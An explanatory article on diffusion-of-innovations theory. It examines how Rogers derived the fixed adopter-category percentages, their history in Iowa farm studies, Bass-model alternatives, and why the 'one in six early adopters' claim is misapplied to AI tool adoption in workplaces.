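# Early adopters as a fixed share of the workforce: the diffusion-of-innovations categories and the spread of AI tools at work

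## The five adopter groups and the claim that their shares are fixed

Diffusion of innovations is the study of how new ideas, tools and practices spread through groups of people. Its best-known scheme divides adopters into five groups by how early they take up something new: innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. The American sociologist Everett Rogers set out the scheme in a 1962 book and gave each group a percentage. Marketers, managers and consultants have repeated the percentages ever since, and many people now treat them as a fact about human beings, believing that in any office or factory about one person in six will try a new tool before everyone else. The same figures now appear in discussions of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, images or code), where employers want to know how many of their workers will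 take up the new tools unprompted and how long the rest will need.

### Diffusion, adoption and the adoption curve

Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The system may be a village, the doctors at one hospital or all the consumers in a country. He defined adoption as a member's decision to make full use of the innovation as the best course available. Members can later reverse that decision, which he called discontinuance.

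For most innovations, the cumulative share of people who have adopted follows a stretched S-shaped curve over time. This adoption curve is almost flat while a handful of people adopt, climbs steeply as others follow them, and flattens again when few people are left to adopt. Its slope differs a great deal between innovations, and between social systems for the same innovation. Rogers sorted people into the five groups solely by innovativeness, his term for how early a person adopts compared with other members of the same system.

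### The five groups

| Group | Share of adopters | Running total | Rogers's word for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Respectable |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Deliberate |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Skeptical |
| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Traditional |

The third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) contains the character sketches that go with the figures. Innovators are eager for new ideas almost to the point of obsession. They have enough money to absorb a failure and can follow technical material, and their friends are often other innovators who live far away. Their neighbours may not think much of them, but they bring in new ideas from outside. Early adopters are more integrated into their local community. Other people ask their advice before trying something new, and they keep that respect by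 choosing well, so they are careful about what they adopt.

People in the early majority adopt just before the average member of the system, after long thought, and seldom lead others. The late majority adopt just after the average, often under pressure from colleagues or neighbours. They have few resources to spare, so they wait until most of the uncertainty has gone. Laggards keep largely to themselves and judge by what earlier generations did. Rogers disliked the negative connotation of "laggard" but expected any replacement to acquire it soon. He also pointed out that waiting may be entirely rational for someone with few resources.

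He also called the five groups "ideal types", meaning simplified portraits for comparison. Real people vary continuously in how early they adopt, with no visible break between groups, and every portrait has exceptions. He obtained the percentages by cutting a bell curve of adoption dates at set distances from its average, not by counting the venturesome or cautious people in a community. The scheme leaves out people who never adopt, which Rogers acknowledged as a difficulty for any innovation that has not reached everyone. The percentages are therefore shares of those who adopt, and the proportion of a population that will ever adopt, its ceiling, has to be determined separately.

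Rogers's early adopters are 13.5% of adopters, but in ordinary speech the term usually includes innovators as well, which gives the familiar figure of 16%, or "one in six".

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

The research behind the scheme began on farms. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, reached Iowa farmers in 1928. It yielded about 20% more per acre than the older varieties, withstood drought better and suited mechanical pickers. But farmers had always saved seed from their own best plants, and now they had to buy new seed every year. Many had been known locally as good judges of seed corn, according to *The Diffusion Process* (Bohlen and Beal, 1957), and the hybrid made that skill worthless.

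Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at what is now Iowa State University, wanted to know why the seed had spread so fast and why some farmers had held back for years. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, he drew up a survey and sent his research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. Ryan and Gross based their 1943 study on 259 of them. Gross asked each farmer to recall when and how he had started using the seed, and collected details about him and his farm.

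After five years, in 1933, only 10% of the 259 farmers had adopted the hybrid seed. The share reached 40% by 1936, and by 1941 all but two had adopted it. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a later bulletin by Ryan and Gross, reports that some Iowa farmers were using the seed at least ten years before others. The earliest adopters had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and they made more trips to Des Moines, the state's largest city.

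Most farmers first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they more often credited a neighbour with persuading them to adopt it, especially if they adopted late. Rogers put the average gap between hearing of the seed and adopting it at about nine years, while *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, the extension bulletin that Bohlen and Beal's report supplemented, gives seven. After adopting, farmers began with a small plot and waited another three or four years before they planted all their corn land with hybrid seed.

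Ryan and Gross concluded from these answers that each farmer's success changed the situation of the farmers around him, and that the seed had spread as a kind of social snowball. The evidence for this well-known conclusion is limited. Gross relied on memories that sometimes went back more than a decade. He also never asked the farmers whom they had talked to, as Rogers pointed out, so nobody could trace the influence from one farm to the next.

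The economic historian Richard Sutch has since disputed the economics of the story too, arguing in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that hybrid corn had no unambiguous advantage over the old varieties as late as 1936. He attributed the early adoptions to a long campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a financial interest in it. He attributed the later ones to the droughts that began in 1934. If Sutch is right, the temperaments of Iowa farmers explain less of the most famous adoption curve, because a government campaign and the weather account for much of its shape.

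### From farm studies to a general theory

Other rural sociologists copied the method for weedkillers, fertilisers, antibiotics and freezers. By 1957 George Beal and Joe Bohlen, also at Iowa State, had summarised 35 such studies. They too described five groups, but theirs were innovators, early adopters, early majority, majority and nonadopters, with no fixed sizes. They thought a community would probably have two or three innovators. They warned that their curve had "no absolute values" on either axis, because one practice might need fifteen years to spread and another five, and some might suit only 30% of farmers.

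Rogers, who had been Beal's doctoral student, generalised the work in 1962. Researchers in rural sociology, education and medicine had been studying the spread of new things largely unaware of one another's work. Drawing on 405 publications, Rogers argued that they had been finding much the same pattern. The last of his five groups, the laggards, eventually adopt, whereas Bohlen and Beal's last group does not. His groups therefore describe only adopters rather than the whole community, so their shares add up to 100% however many people adopt. Revised editions of his book followed in 1971, 1983, 1995 and 2003, by which time Rogers counted more than 5,200 diffusion studies.

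### The 16% in talk about AI

*Beyond early adopters*, an essay by the design consultancy Smart Design on how to design AI products, cites Rogers for the statement that early adopters are "only about 16% of a total market". It describes the other "84%" as people who find writing prompts tiresome, distrust technology companies and feel worn out by screens, and it places readers who think of themselves as tech-savvy in the 16%. Smart Design had interviewed people for companies such as Meta and Google, but the figure comes from Rogers, not from those interviews. Rogers meant a share of eventual adopters, which the consultancy turned into a share of the whole market and then into a type of person. A manager who expects one employee in six to take to a new AI assistant likewise treats the figure as a share of the whole workforce.

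Programmers also tell the corn story. In 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that habitual use of AI was now a basic expectation. Kent Beck, a well-known software developer, replied in his newsletter that change does not work like that. He retold the study of the 259 farmers, advised companies to rely on success stories among peers, and judged that most uses of AI were "still in the early adopter phase", with the steep part of the curve to come. He gave no percentages, but his claim about the phase depends on them, because nobody can place AI on the curve without some idea of how many people will eventually adopt it and what counts as adopting it. Beck partly concedes this when he writes that failure and success look the same at the start.

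### Three readings of "a fixed share"

People who say that early adopters are a fixed share of the workforce may have any of three claims in mind.

On the definitional reading, the share is fixed because Rogers defined it that way. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 staff introduces a dictation tool and 500 of them eventually use it. The first 80 users, 16% of the 500, are its innovators and early adopters, whether they took a week or five years. No survey could contradict this, because any list of people in order of adoption has a first 16%. A survey can check only who adopted, in what order, and how many did so by the end. The share of the workforce, however, varies with the total number of adopters. The 80 are 8% of the hospital's staff, but if only 200 people had ever taken up the tool, the first 16% would have been 32 people, or about 3% of staff.

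Under the trait reading, roughly one worker in six is disposed to adopt first, whatever the technology. The accountant who brought the first spreadsheet into her office would also have had the first smartphone there and would now be the first to use a chatbot. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people through several unrelated innovations and see whether the same ones keep adopting first, and whether they make up about a sixth of the group each time. A single adoption curve is not enough. The first 16% of Ryan and Gross's adopters were about 41 farmers, but their place on the corn curve does not show whether they were also the first to buy tractors.

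On the timing reading, about the same share of every workforce will have adopted a tool a given time after it appears, so if 16% of programmers use a chatbot at work after two years, 16% of nurses will too. Testing this means comparing workforces the same length of time after the launch, with the same measure of use. Rogers himself had evidence against any general rule of this kind. In a study of Korean villages where the government had promoted the same contraceptive methods for ten years, 57% of eligible couples in one village had adopted family planning, compared with 26% in another. He attributed the difference to the villages' norms and their leaders' attitudes.

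These claims are easy to confuse. People quote the 16% confidently because, on the definitional reading, it is true by definition. But the practical advice they draw from it, to find the one in six and expect the rest to follow in time, depends on the trait and timing readings, which could be false.

### What counts as using AI at work

All three readings depend on being able to tell who has adopted, which was difficult even with hybrid corn. Bohlen and Beal distinguished trial, meaning small experimental use, from adoption, meaning large-scale, continued use by someone satisfied with the result. By that standard, a farmer with six acres of hybrid seed and a hundred of the old kind was still at the trial stage, but a researcher who asked only for the year of his first planting would have counted him as an adopter.

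Counting land instead of farmers gives another figure. Robinson and Zuber (1942), in *The 1941 Iowa corn yield test*, reported that hybrid seed covered 3.1% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and about 95% in 1941. Yet 10% of farmers in Ryan and Gross's two communities had adopted it by 1933. The gap partly reflects differences between those communities and the whole state, but a farmer who starts with a small plot also counts as an adopter while most of his corn acreage is still planted with other seed.

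Trying generative AI takes almost no effort, and a worker can ask a chatbot one question and never return. Survey researchers therefore ask about frequency. The usual thresholds are whether a person has ever used AI at work, or has used it in the past month, in the past week or every day. Everyone who meets a stricter threshold also meets the looser ones, so a stricter threshold can never give a larger share. In an office of 100 people, for example, 60 might have tried AI for some task, 40 used it in the past month, 25 used it in the past week and 10 use it daily. If everyone there will eventually adopt AI, the office is already well into its late majority when counted by those who have ever used it. It is in the early majority by monthly or weekly use, and still in the early adopter stage by daily use.

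Real estimates of adoption also depend on who counts as an adopter. Smart Design cites a poll by the research company Ipsos in which almost everyone in the United States had dabbled in AI and one in ten used it often. Counting dabblers would suggest that diffusion is nearly over, but Smart Design counts frequent users and concludes that AI is stuck at "the chasm", the gap that marketing writers place between the early adopters and the early majority. The poll covers Americans in general, so it does not measure the share of workers who use AI for their work.

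The choice of threshold affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. The number of people who have ever used a tool cannot go down, but the number who used it last week falls when people give it up, and Rogers's S-curve never falls. The strictest threshold is also not necessarily the most accurate. Bohlen and Beal counted people as adopters if they had accepted a practice as good and meant to keep it, even if they did not use it constantly. By that standard, a bookkeeper who uses AI once a month to draft the same report, and means to continue, has adopted it, though most surveys of weekly use would miss her. Her colleague who used it every day for two weeks because his manager was watching would not count as an adopter, since he had not accepted it as good or decided to keep it.

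## How Rogers derived the percentages

Early researchers on the spread of new practices each had their own labels for the people who adopted first or last. Among the labels Rogers collected, the keenest adopters were "progressists", "high-triers" or "lighthouses", and the slowest were "drones" or "diehards". Because studies differed in both their labels and how they divided adopters into groups, their findings were hard to compare. In *Categorising the Adopters of Agricultural Practices*, Rogers (1958) proposed a common method, from which the five percentages are calculated. His book made the method famous four years later.

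### Cutting the bell curve

A researcher lists the date on which each person adopted the innovation, then calculates the mean (average) date and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the dates are spread around the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Rogers assumed that the dates follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. On any normal curve, about 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

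Rogers divided the curve into five groups by drawing lines at two standard deviations before the mean, one standard deviation before it, the mean, and one standard deviation after it.

| Group | Date of adoption | Exact area under the curve | Rogers's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than 2 standard deviations before the mean | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | Between 2 and 1 before the mean | 13.6% | 13.5% |
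| Early majority | Between 1 before the mean and the mean | 34.1% | 34% |
| Late majority | Between the mean and 1 after it | 34.1% | 34% |
| Laggards | More than 1 after the mean | 15.9% | 16% |

*The Construction of Innovativeness Scales* (Rogers, Havens and Cartano, 1962), a guide to scoring farmers, gives running totals of 2.3%, 15.9%, 50.0% and 84.1%, which match the exact areas under the normal curve. Each of Rogers's figures is the exact area rounded to the nearest half point. He called them approximate, but the rounding hardly matters because innovators and early adopters together make up about 16% with or without it.

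Three of the groups lie before the mean and only two after it. Rogers could have cut again at two standard deviations after the mean, which would have split the laggards into a group of 13.5% and a final 2.5%. He decided against it because he thought laggards were much alike, whereas innovators and early adopters seemed too different to merge. The number of groups therefore came from his judgement of the people in them, not from the curve.

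### Why the shares never change

Suppose people adopt a phone app two years after its launch on average, with a standard deviation of six months, and farmers adopt a new way of ploughing after twenty years on average, with a standard deviation of five years. The first 16% are the people who adopted the app within 18 months and the farmers who changed their ploughing within 15 years. The share is the same in both cases because 15.9% of any normal curve lies more than one standard deviation before the mean. The figure comes from the sorting method, so a researcher who sorts adopters this way and reports that 16% were innovators or early adopters has learned nothing about them from it.

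The shares depend on the shape of the curve. If the same number of people adopted every month until everyone had, Rogers's cutoffs would yield no innovators and 21% early adopters. Data on adoption dates can therefore show whether a curve is normal, but if it is, the combined 16% share of innovators and early adopters follows automatically.

Beal and Rogers (1960), in *The Adoption of Two Farm Practices in a Central Iowa Community*, applied the method to real data from 1955 interviews with 148 farmers. By then 129 of them had adopted 2,4-D, a weedkiller first sold in Iowa in 1945. Their adoption dates have a mean of 1950 and a standard deviation of about 2.6 years, so the cutoff for innovators falls before the weedkiller went on sale. Beal and Rogers still counted the five farmers who adopted it in 1945 as innovators.

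Beal and Rogers's middle groups were also uneven, with 20.9% of adopters in the early majority and 43.4% in the late majority, instead of the 34% the method calls for in each. Farmers had given only the year of adoption, so all 26 who adopted in 1950 had to go on one side of the mean. Beal and Rogers explained that such crude dates could not produce "the exact percentage desired" in each group. They treated the percentages as a target and attributed any departure to measurement.

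Beal and Rogers also tested whether the curves were normal. The adoption dates for the weedkiller passed the test, but those for antibiotics in pig feed, which 105 of the farmers had adopted, did not. They described both curves as essentially normal and used the same five groups for both.

### Shares of adopters and shares of a workforce

Because the percentages are shares of adopters only, turning one into a share of a whole workforce means multiplying it by the ceiling. In a workforce of 1,000 where 600 people will eventually use a tool, the groups look like this:

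| Group | Share of adopters | People | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 15 | 1.5% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 81 | 8.1% |
| Early majority | 34% | 204 | 20.4% |
| Late majority | 34% | 204 | 20.4% |
| Laggards | 16% | 96 | 9.6% |
| Never adopt | – | 400 | 40% |

If 60% of a workforce of 1,000 eventually adopts a tool, the first 16% of adopters are 96 people, or 9.6% of the workforce. They would be 4.8% of the workforce if 30% adopted and 14.4% if 90% did. They are 16% of the workforce only if everybody adopts. The Iowa farmers show the same effect. Beal and Rogers classed 25 of the 148 farmers (17%) as innovators or early adopters for the weedkiller, but only 15 (10%) for antibiotics, partly because 43 farmers had not adopted antibiotics at all.

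Nobody can assign people to the groups with confidence until adoption has finished. The 96 people a manager finds using the tool today are the innovators and early adopters if 600 people eventually use it, but half of all adopters if only 192 do. Every later adoption also changes the mean and standard deviation. If Beal and Rogers had done their interviews at the end of 1950, when 78 farmers had adopted the weedkiller, the mean would have fallen in 1948 and the 26 farmers who adopted in 1950 would have counted as laggards. With five more years of dates, those 26 were in the middle of the curve. Even in 1955 the count was probably incomplete, because eight farmers had adopted that year.

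Beal and Rogers suggested that people who never adopt, and so have no place on the curve, might form a sixth category. Rogers later proposed scoring people on many innovations at once instead, and he described the method in a 1962 guide with Havens and Cartano. For each innovation, the researcher ranks 145 farmers by date of adoption and gives them scores from 9 down to 0. The 15 farmers who had never used 2,4-D are ranked last, and each receives a 1. Farmers who could not have used an innovation are not scored on it. This applied to 22 farmers for a new variety of oats, because they bought all their feed and kept their land in pasture. Each farmer's final score is his average across the innovations that applied to him, and the guide recommends using at least 14 or 15 innovations.

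The scale gives every farmer a score, including those who adopted little or nothing. But the researcher assigns the scores in fixed proportions, so about 16% of farmers receive a 7, 8 or 9 for each innovation, whatever the adoption dates were. Rogers and colleagues explained that these fixed proportions turn the dates into a normal distribution. The percentages on a single adoption curve are shares of adopters, but on the scale they are shares of all farmers in the survey.

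*Adopters of New Farm Ideas* (Bohlen, Coughenour and colleagues), a bulletin for farm advisers that Rogers helped to write, puts innovators at about one farmer in forty, early adopters at one in eight and the last adopters at possibly one in six in the Midwest. This wording presents shares of adopters as shares of all farmers, and readers of farm bulletins had little chance of noticing the difference. The bulletin does warn that farmers in a small area may not fall into these proportions. That warning matters for anyone who applies the figures to an office, since one in forty would be half a person in a team of 20.

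### Why Rogers expected a bell curve

Rogers expected adoption dates to follow a normal curve partly because people learn about new things from each other. If the first adopter tells two people, and each of them tells two more, adoption grows like an unchecked epidemic. Rogers called this growing pressure from peers the diffusion effect. It weakens once about half the group has adopted, because adopters meet fewer people who have not already heard. He also compared a community to a person learning a skill, whose gains are small at first, then large, then small again as little remains to learn. Finally, he noted that many human traits are normally distributed.

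Rogers admitted that the assumptions behind the epidemic example seldom hold, because distance and differences in status keep people from mixing freely. Even if adoption did spread purely by contact, and slowed only because people ran out of others to tell, the result would be a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped but not normal. Cutting that curve at Rogers's four lines gives 2.6%, 11.4%, 36%, 36% and 14%. His own explanation of the curve therefore implies that the first two groups together make up 14% rather than 16%, although the difference is too small to matter in most surveys.

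Evidence on the normal curve is mixed. Rogers cited studies of farm and consumer innovations in the United States, India and elsewhere whose adoption curves were close to normal. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, fitted a normal curve to the dates when 834 readers of computer magazines had acquired a personal computer. The fitted curve ran below the actual cumulative total for years and caught up only in 1986, the ninth year of the data. These readers were keener on computers than most people, so their curve may not resemble the general public's, but the normal shape clearly needs checking before anyone uses the percentages.

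### Rogers's defence and the charge of arbitrariness

Rogers wanted a set of categories to cover everyone, put nobody in two groups and rest on a single principle. His own scheme meets all three conditions, except that it leaves out non-adopters. Mahajan and colleagues add that the scheme is easy to use and that its fixed definitions let researchers compare studies. Researchers can ask, for example, whether the early adopters of a weedkiller and the early adopters of a contraceptive both had more schooling than their neighbours, even though the line between the groups is a convention.

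Rogers compared the five groups to upper, middle and lower class, which also divide a continuous scale and lose some detail. He did not think his groups were natural kinds of people, and he warned that these ideal types were no substitute for studying actual adopters.

Critics have objected that the sizes are arbitrary. Mahajan and colleagues asked why innovators should be the first 2.5% of adopters, and laggards the last 16%, for every new product, and found no justification in Rogers's work. Ending the early adopter group half a standard deviation earlier would have put 6.7% of adopters in the first two groups, and ending it half a standard deviation later would have put 30.8% there, according to the running totals in the 1962 scoring guide.

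Mahajan and colleagues found a partial justification that Rogers had missed. On a normal curve, the number of new adopters rises faster and faster until one standard deviation before the mean, then rises more slowly until the mean. The line at 16% therefore marks a real change in the pace of adoption, provided that the curve is normal. There is no such change at two standard deviations before the mean, where Rogers separated innovators from early adopters. Mahajan and colleagues applied the same idea to another adoption curve, the Bass model, and got group sizes that differ between products.

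In 1973 the marketing researcher Robert Peterson proposed adopter categories without fixed sizes. His method, as Mahajan and colleagues describe it, sorts the adoption dates and divides them into consecutive groups so that the dates within each group are as close together as possible. The researcher tries two groups, then three, then four, and stops when another group brings no significant improvement. Suppose nine office workers adopt a tool in months 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 22, 23 and 24. The sum of the squared distances between each date and its group's average is 127.5 with the best split into two groups. It falls to 6 with three groups and only to 4.5 with four. The researcher therefore uses three groups, and the earliest contains a third of the adopters.

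Peterson's method does not assume a bell curve, so it cannot forecast how many people will adopt next. The number and size of its groups differ from product to product, so researchers cannot easily compare the early adopters of one with those of another. The groups also depend on how long the researcher collects data. If she had stopped after month 12, the same office would have had two groups, and the earlier one would have contained half the adopters.

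Survey researchers now face the same choice between fixed group sizes and comparable groups. Brady Lund (2025), in *Diffusion of Innovations: Still a Relevant Theory for Studying Library Technology*, describes questionnaires that ask people how early they adopt new things and how much they know about them, then use each person's average score to assign an adopter category. Among college students and staff, innovators and early adopters often outnumber the two majority groups. Lund takes this as a sign that the model may need revising, though he also thinks respondents flatter themselves. Either way, the results don't test Rogers's percentages, which are based on when people adopt, because the questionnaires record only how people rate themselves.

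Lund also considers ranking the scores and calling the top 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters and so on. That would reproduce Rogers's shares exactly, but only by relabelling people. Someone who averaged 5.28 out of 6 and described herself as one of the first to try anything new would be placed in the early majority if 16% of her colleagues had scored higher.

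## Group sizes when they are calculated from adoption data

Mahajan and colleagues calculated the group sizes from adoption curves, whereas Rogers fixed them in advance. They used the Bass model, an equation for forecasting the sales of new products, to produce curves for eleven household products. They then cut each curve at the points where its pace changed and calculated the share of adopters between the cuts.

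### The Bass model

The American marketing researcher Frank Bass set out the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products, including refrigerators, clothes dryers and television sets. He assumed that the time at which a person first buys a product depends on how many other people have already bought it. In symbols:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

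F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The share still to adopt is 1 − F, and p + qF is the rate at which those people adopt. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, describe p as the effect of outside influence, such as advertising, and q as the effect of people who have already adopted. The equation multiplies q by F because earlier adopters have more influence as their number grows. Researchers dispute whether q measures imitation, but the group sizes depend only on the shape of the curve.

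Suppose 1,000 people will eventually buy a product, with p at 0.02 a year and q at 0.4. At launch, only outside influence drives sales, which run at 20 a year. Once 100 people have bought, each of the other 900 buys at a rate of 0.02 + 0.04 a year, and sales reach 54 a year. Sales run at 110 a year when half have bought, and fall to 38 a year when only 100 people are left. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

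The slow start happens only if q is larger than p. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, the same 1,000 people would start buying at a rate of 300 a year, which would fall to 279 after 100 purchases and 175 after 500. Sales fall from the start because each purchase removes a potential buyer and does little to persuade anyone else.

The equation has an exact solution, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*. If E stands for e^(−(p+q)t), which shrinks from 1 at launch towards 0, the solution is:

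F(t) = p(1 − E) / (p + qE)

Multiplying F by the ceiling gives the number of adopters. Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), when a share of ½(1 − p/q) of eventual buyers has adopted. In the example with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, sales peak after about seven years, when 47.5% of eventual buyers have adopted. A Bass curve therefore peaks slightly before the halfway point, which is where a normal curve peaks.

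### Bass's innovators and Rogers's innovators

Bass called people who respond to outside influence "innovators" and people who respond to earlier adopters "imitators". Rogers defined innovators as the first 2.5% of adopters. Someone can therefore meet one definition of an innovator but not the other. For example, a woman who buys a refrigerator thirty years after its launch because of an advertisement is an innovator in Bass's sense but a laggard in Rogers's.

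Mahajan and colleagues calculated what share of a product's eventual adopters are innovators in Bass's sense, meaning buyers who respond to outside influence. The share is (p/q) × ln(1 + q/p), which comes to about 26% for black and white television sets and 5% for refrigerators. Only a third of the television innovators bought before the early majority began, and the rest were spread through the later groups, including the laggards. For refrigerators, 65% of the innovators bought before the early majority.

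Mahajan and colleagues therefore recommended calling p and q the coefficients of external and internal influence instead of innovation and imitation. Langrené and colleagues still describe p as the behaviour of early adopters and q as that of latecomers. This is only loosely right, because both kinds of influence act on everyone who has not yet adopted. As a result, p alone does not give the number of early adopters.

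### Cutting the curve where its pace changes

To find the number of early adopters, Mahajan and colleagues looked for turning points in the pace of sales, like the one at Rogers's 16% line on a normal curve. They found two on the Bass curve, one on each side of the peak. Yearly sales rise faster and faster until the first, T1, and then more and more slowly until the peak. After the peak, they fall faster and faster until the second, T2, and then more and more slowly.

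These times are the boundaries between the groups. Everyone who adopts before T1 is an innovator or an early adopter. The early majority adopt between T1 and the peak, the late majority between the peak and T2, and the laggards after T2.

Finding the share of people who have adopted by T1 takes a little algebra. T1 and T2 are the points at which the second derivative of the sales rate is zero. If r stands for p/q, that condition reduces to a quadratic equation in F:

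6F² − 6(1 − r)F + (1 − r)² − 2r = 0

Its two solutions are F = ½(1 − r) ± (1 + r)/√12. The smaller one is the share who have adopted by T1:

F(T1) = 0.211 − 0.789(p/q)

The size of the early group therefore depends only on the ratio of outside influence (p) to the influence of earlier adopters (q). Doubling both p and q makes a product spread twice as fast and leaves the group sizes unchanged.

Mahajan and colleagues applied the formulas to the values of p and q that Bass had estimated for his eleven products. They also surveyed owners of personal computers.

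| Group | Rogers | Bass's 11 products | Owners of personal computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 0.2 to 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 9.5 to 20.0% | 16.6% |
| *Both early groups together* | *16%* | *12.3 to 20.2%* | *18.5%* |
| Early majority | 34% | 29.1 to 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Late majority | 34% | 29.1 to 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Laggards | 16% | 21.4 to 23.5% | 21.9% |

In their comparison with Rogers, Mahajan and colleagues give a range of 12.3 to 20.2% for early adopters, alongside his 13.5%. Their own product-by-product results give 9.5 to 20.0%. The first range matches innovators and early adopters combined, so it should be compared with Rogers's 16%.

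The split between innovators and early adopters is also the weakest part of the scheme. Mahajan and colleagues set the share of innovators equal to p, reasoning that this fraction of adopters starts the process. But p is a rate per unit of time. A p of 0.02 a year is about 0.0017 a month, so a researcher who counted in months would find a twelfth as many innovators among the same buyers. With p at 0.1 a year and q at 0.7, innovators would make up 10% of adopters and both early groups together 9.9%, so the early adopters' share would be negative. The combined share is the same in months as in years because it depends only on p/q.

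### How far the early share moves

Across Bass's eleven products, the two early groups together average 16.8% of adopters, and Mahajan and colleagues called the similarity to Rogers's scheme "noteworthy". Individual products differ more, as these five show:

| Product | q/p | Both early groups | Years until T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white television sets | 9.0 | 12.3% | 3.1 |
| Steam irons | 11.4 | 14.2% | 3.1 |
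| Water softeners | 16.8 | 16.4% | 4.8 |
| Record players | 26.4 | 18.1% | 2.9 |
| Electric refrigerators | 85.7 | 20.2% | 14.3 |

The share of early buyers was almost two-thirds larger for refrigerators than for television sets, but the dates vary far more than the shares. The early group was complete within three years for record players and took more than fourteen years for refrigerators, which is evidence against the timing interpretation, at least for household goods. Record players had 18% of their eventual buyers by a date when refrigerators had hardly begun to sell.

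The similarity to 16% partly results from the formula. As p shrinks towards zero, F(T1) rises towards 21.1% but never exceeds it. The early share is between 13% and 21% whenever q is more than ten times p, and q was more than nine times p for all of Bass's products. The agreement with Rogers therefore reflects how much larger q usually is than p, and is not evidence that a sixth of any population is inclined to adopt first.

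At the other extreme, the early group disappears, because F(T1) reaches zero when q is only about 3.7 times p. If a company put a new app on every employee's phone and told them all to use it, p might be 0.3 a year and q 0.9. The number of new users a year would still rise at first, but the rise would slow from the first day, so there would be no period of accelerating growth and no early group. A third of the eventual users would adopt before the peak, and this method would put all of them in the early majority, whereas Rogers's fixed percentages would still put the first 16% in the two early groups.

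### The survey of computer owners

Mahajan and colleagues tested the scheme on individual people as well as sales totals. In autumn 1988, subscribers of 23 computer magazines received a seven-page questionnaire by post, and slightly over half replied. Of the 860 usable replies, 834 came from people who had acquired a personal computer, the earliest in 1978. The Bass curve that best fitted their acquisition dates had p = 0.02 and q = 0.58. The formula for F(T1) gives 0.211 − 0.789 × 0.0345, or 18.4%. Mahajan and colleagues report 18.5%, and the difference comes from rounding p and q.

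In a group of 834, 18.5% is about 154 people, compared with 133 on Rogers's rule. The Bass curve gives the larger number because it has more people adopting by the same point in time. The normal curve that Mahajan and colleagues fitted to the same data has a mean of 6.1 years and a standard deviation of 2.48, so Rogers's line falls about 3.6 years in, which is also where T1 falls on the Bass curve.

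As Mahajan and colleagues expected from earlier research, people who got a computer sooner had more schooling and higher incomes, used more kinds of software and rated themselves more expert. But the early group, which is supposed to make up the first one in six, was much like the early majority. In the early group, 44% often advised others on which computer to buy, compared with 41% of the early majority, 26% of the late majority and 10% of the laggards. In both the early group and the early majority, 67% helped to choose computers for their organisations. These two groups did not differ significantly in hours of use, software or expertise, although the early group read more computer magazines.

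The pace of sales changes at T1, but in this survey the people who bought before and after it were not distinct kinds of people. The larger differences were between the early majority and the late majority. A survey of the whole public, rather than computer enthusiasts, might have found a wider gap between the first buyers and those who bought next.

### How p and q vary

Eleven household goods and one magazine survey are a narrow basis for a general figure. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications from 15 articles and related p and q to the type of innovation, the country, and how each researcher had built and estimated the model. *Cross-national "Laws" and Differences in Market Response*, by Farley and Lehmann, later summarised the results, giving an average p of 0.02 and an average q of 0.35 after adjusting for differences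 between the studies. With those values, the early group is 16.6% of adopters, close to Rogers's 16%.

The estimates vary a good deal around these averages. The coefficient p was fairly stable under most conditions, but it was much larger in European studies than in American ones, by about twice the overall average. Farley and Lehmann suspected that part of this gap was not real. Most of the products had gone on sale in the United States first, so the model would count Europeans who copied Americans as responding to outside influence. A real gap would change the group sizes. With q at 0.35, a rise in p from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the early share from 19% to 10%.

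The coefficient q hardly differed between countries. It varied with the type of product, and it varied most with which other variables, such as price, the researcher had included in the equation. Two researchers with the same sales figures could therefore arrive at different values, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat q as a fact about buyers. Together, the factors that Sultan and colleagues examined explained 32% of the variation in p and 42% of the variation in q.

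Later estimates give a somewhat wider range. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, summarises a 2007 review by Deepa Chandrasekaran and Gerard Tellis in which the average p runs from 0.0007 to 0.03 and the average q from 0.38 to 0.53. The early share would then be between 15% and 21%. Industrial and medical innovations had a higher q than consumer goods, so their early shares would be towards the top of that range.

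The same review gives average ceilings of 52% of the population in developed countries and 17% in developing ones. By the formula, the early group is about 21% of adopters in both, or about 11% of the population in developed countries and under 4% in developing ones. Even with calculated percentages in place of Rogers's fixed ones, the ceiling is needed to find a group's share of the population.

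### Estimating the curve before it is finished

All these calculations assume that p, q and the ceiling are known. That is reasonable for refrigerators or steam irons, because the sales records cover most of the curve. Mahajan and colleagues warned that the estimates are stable only if the data include the peak. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* concludes that "if you have the peaks, you don't need the model".

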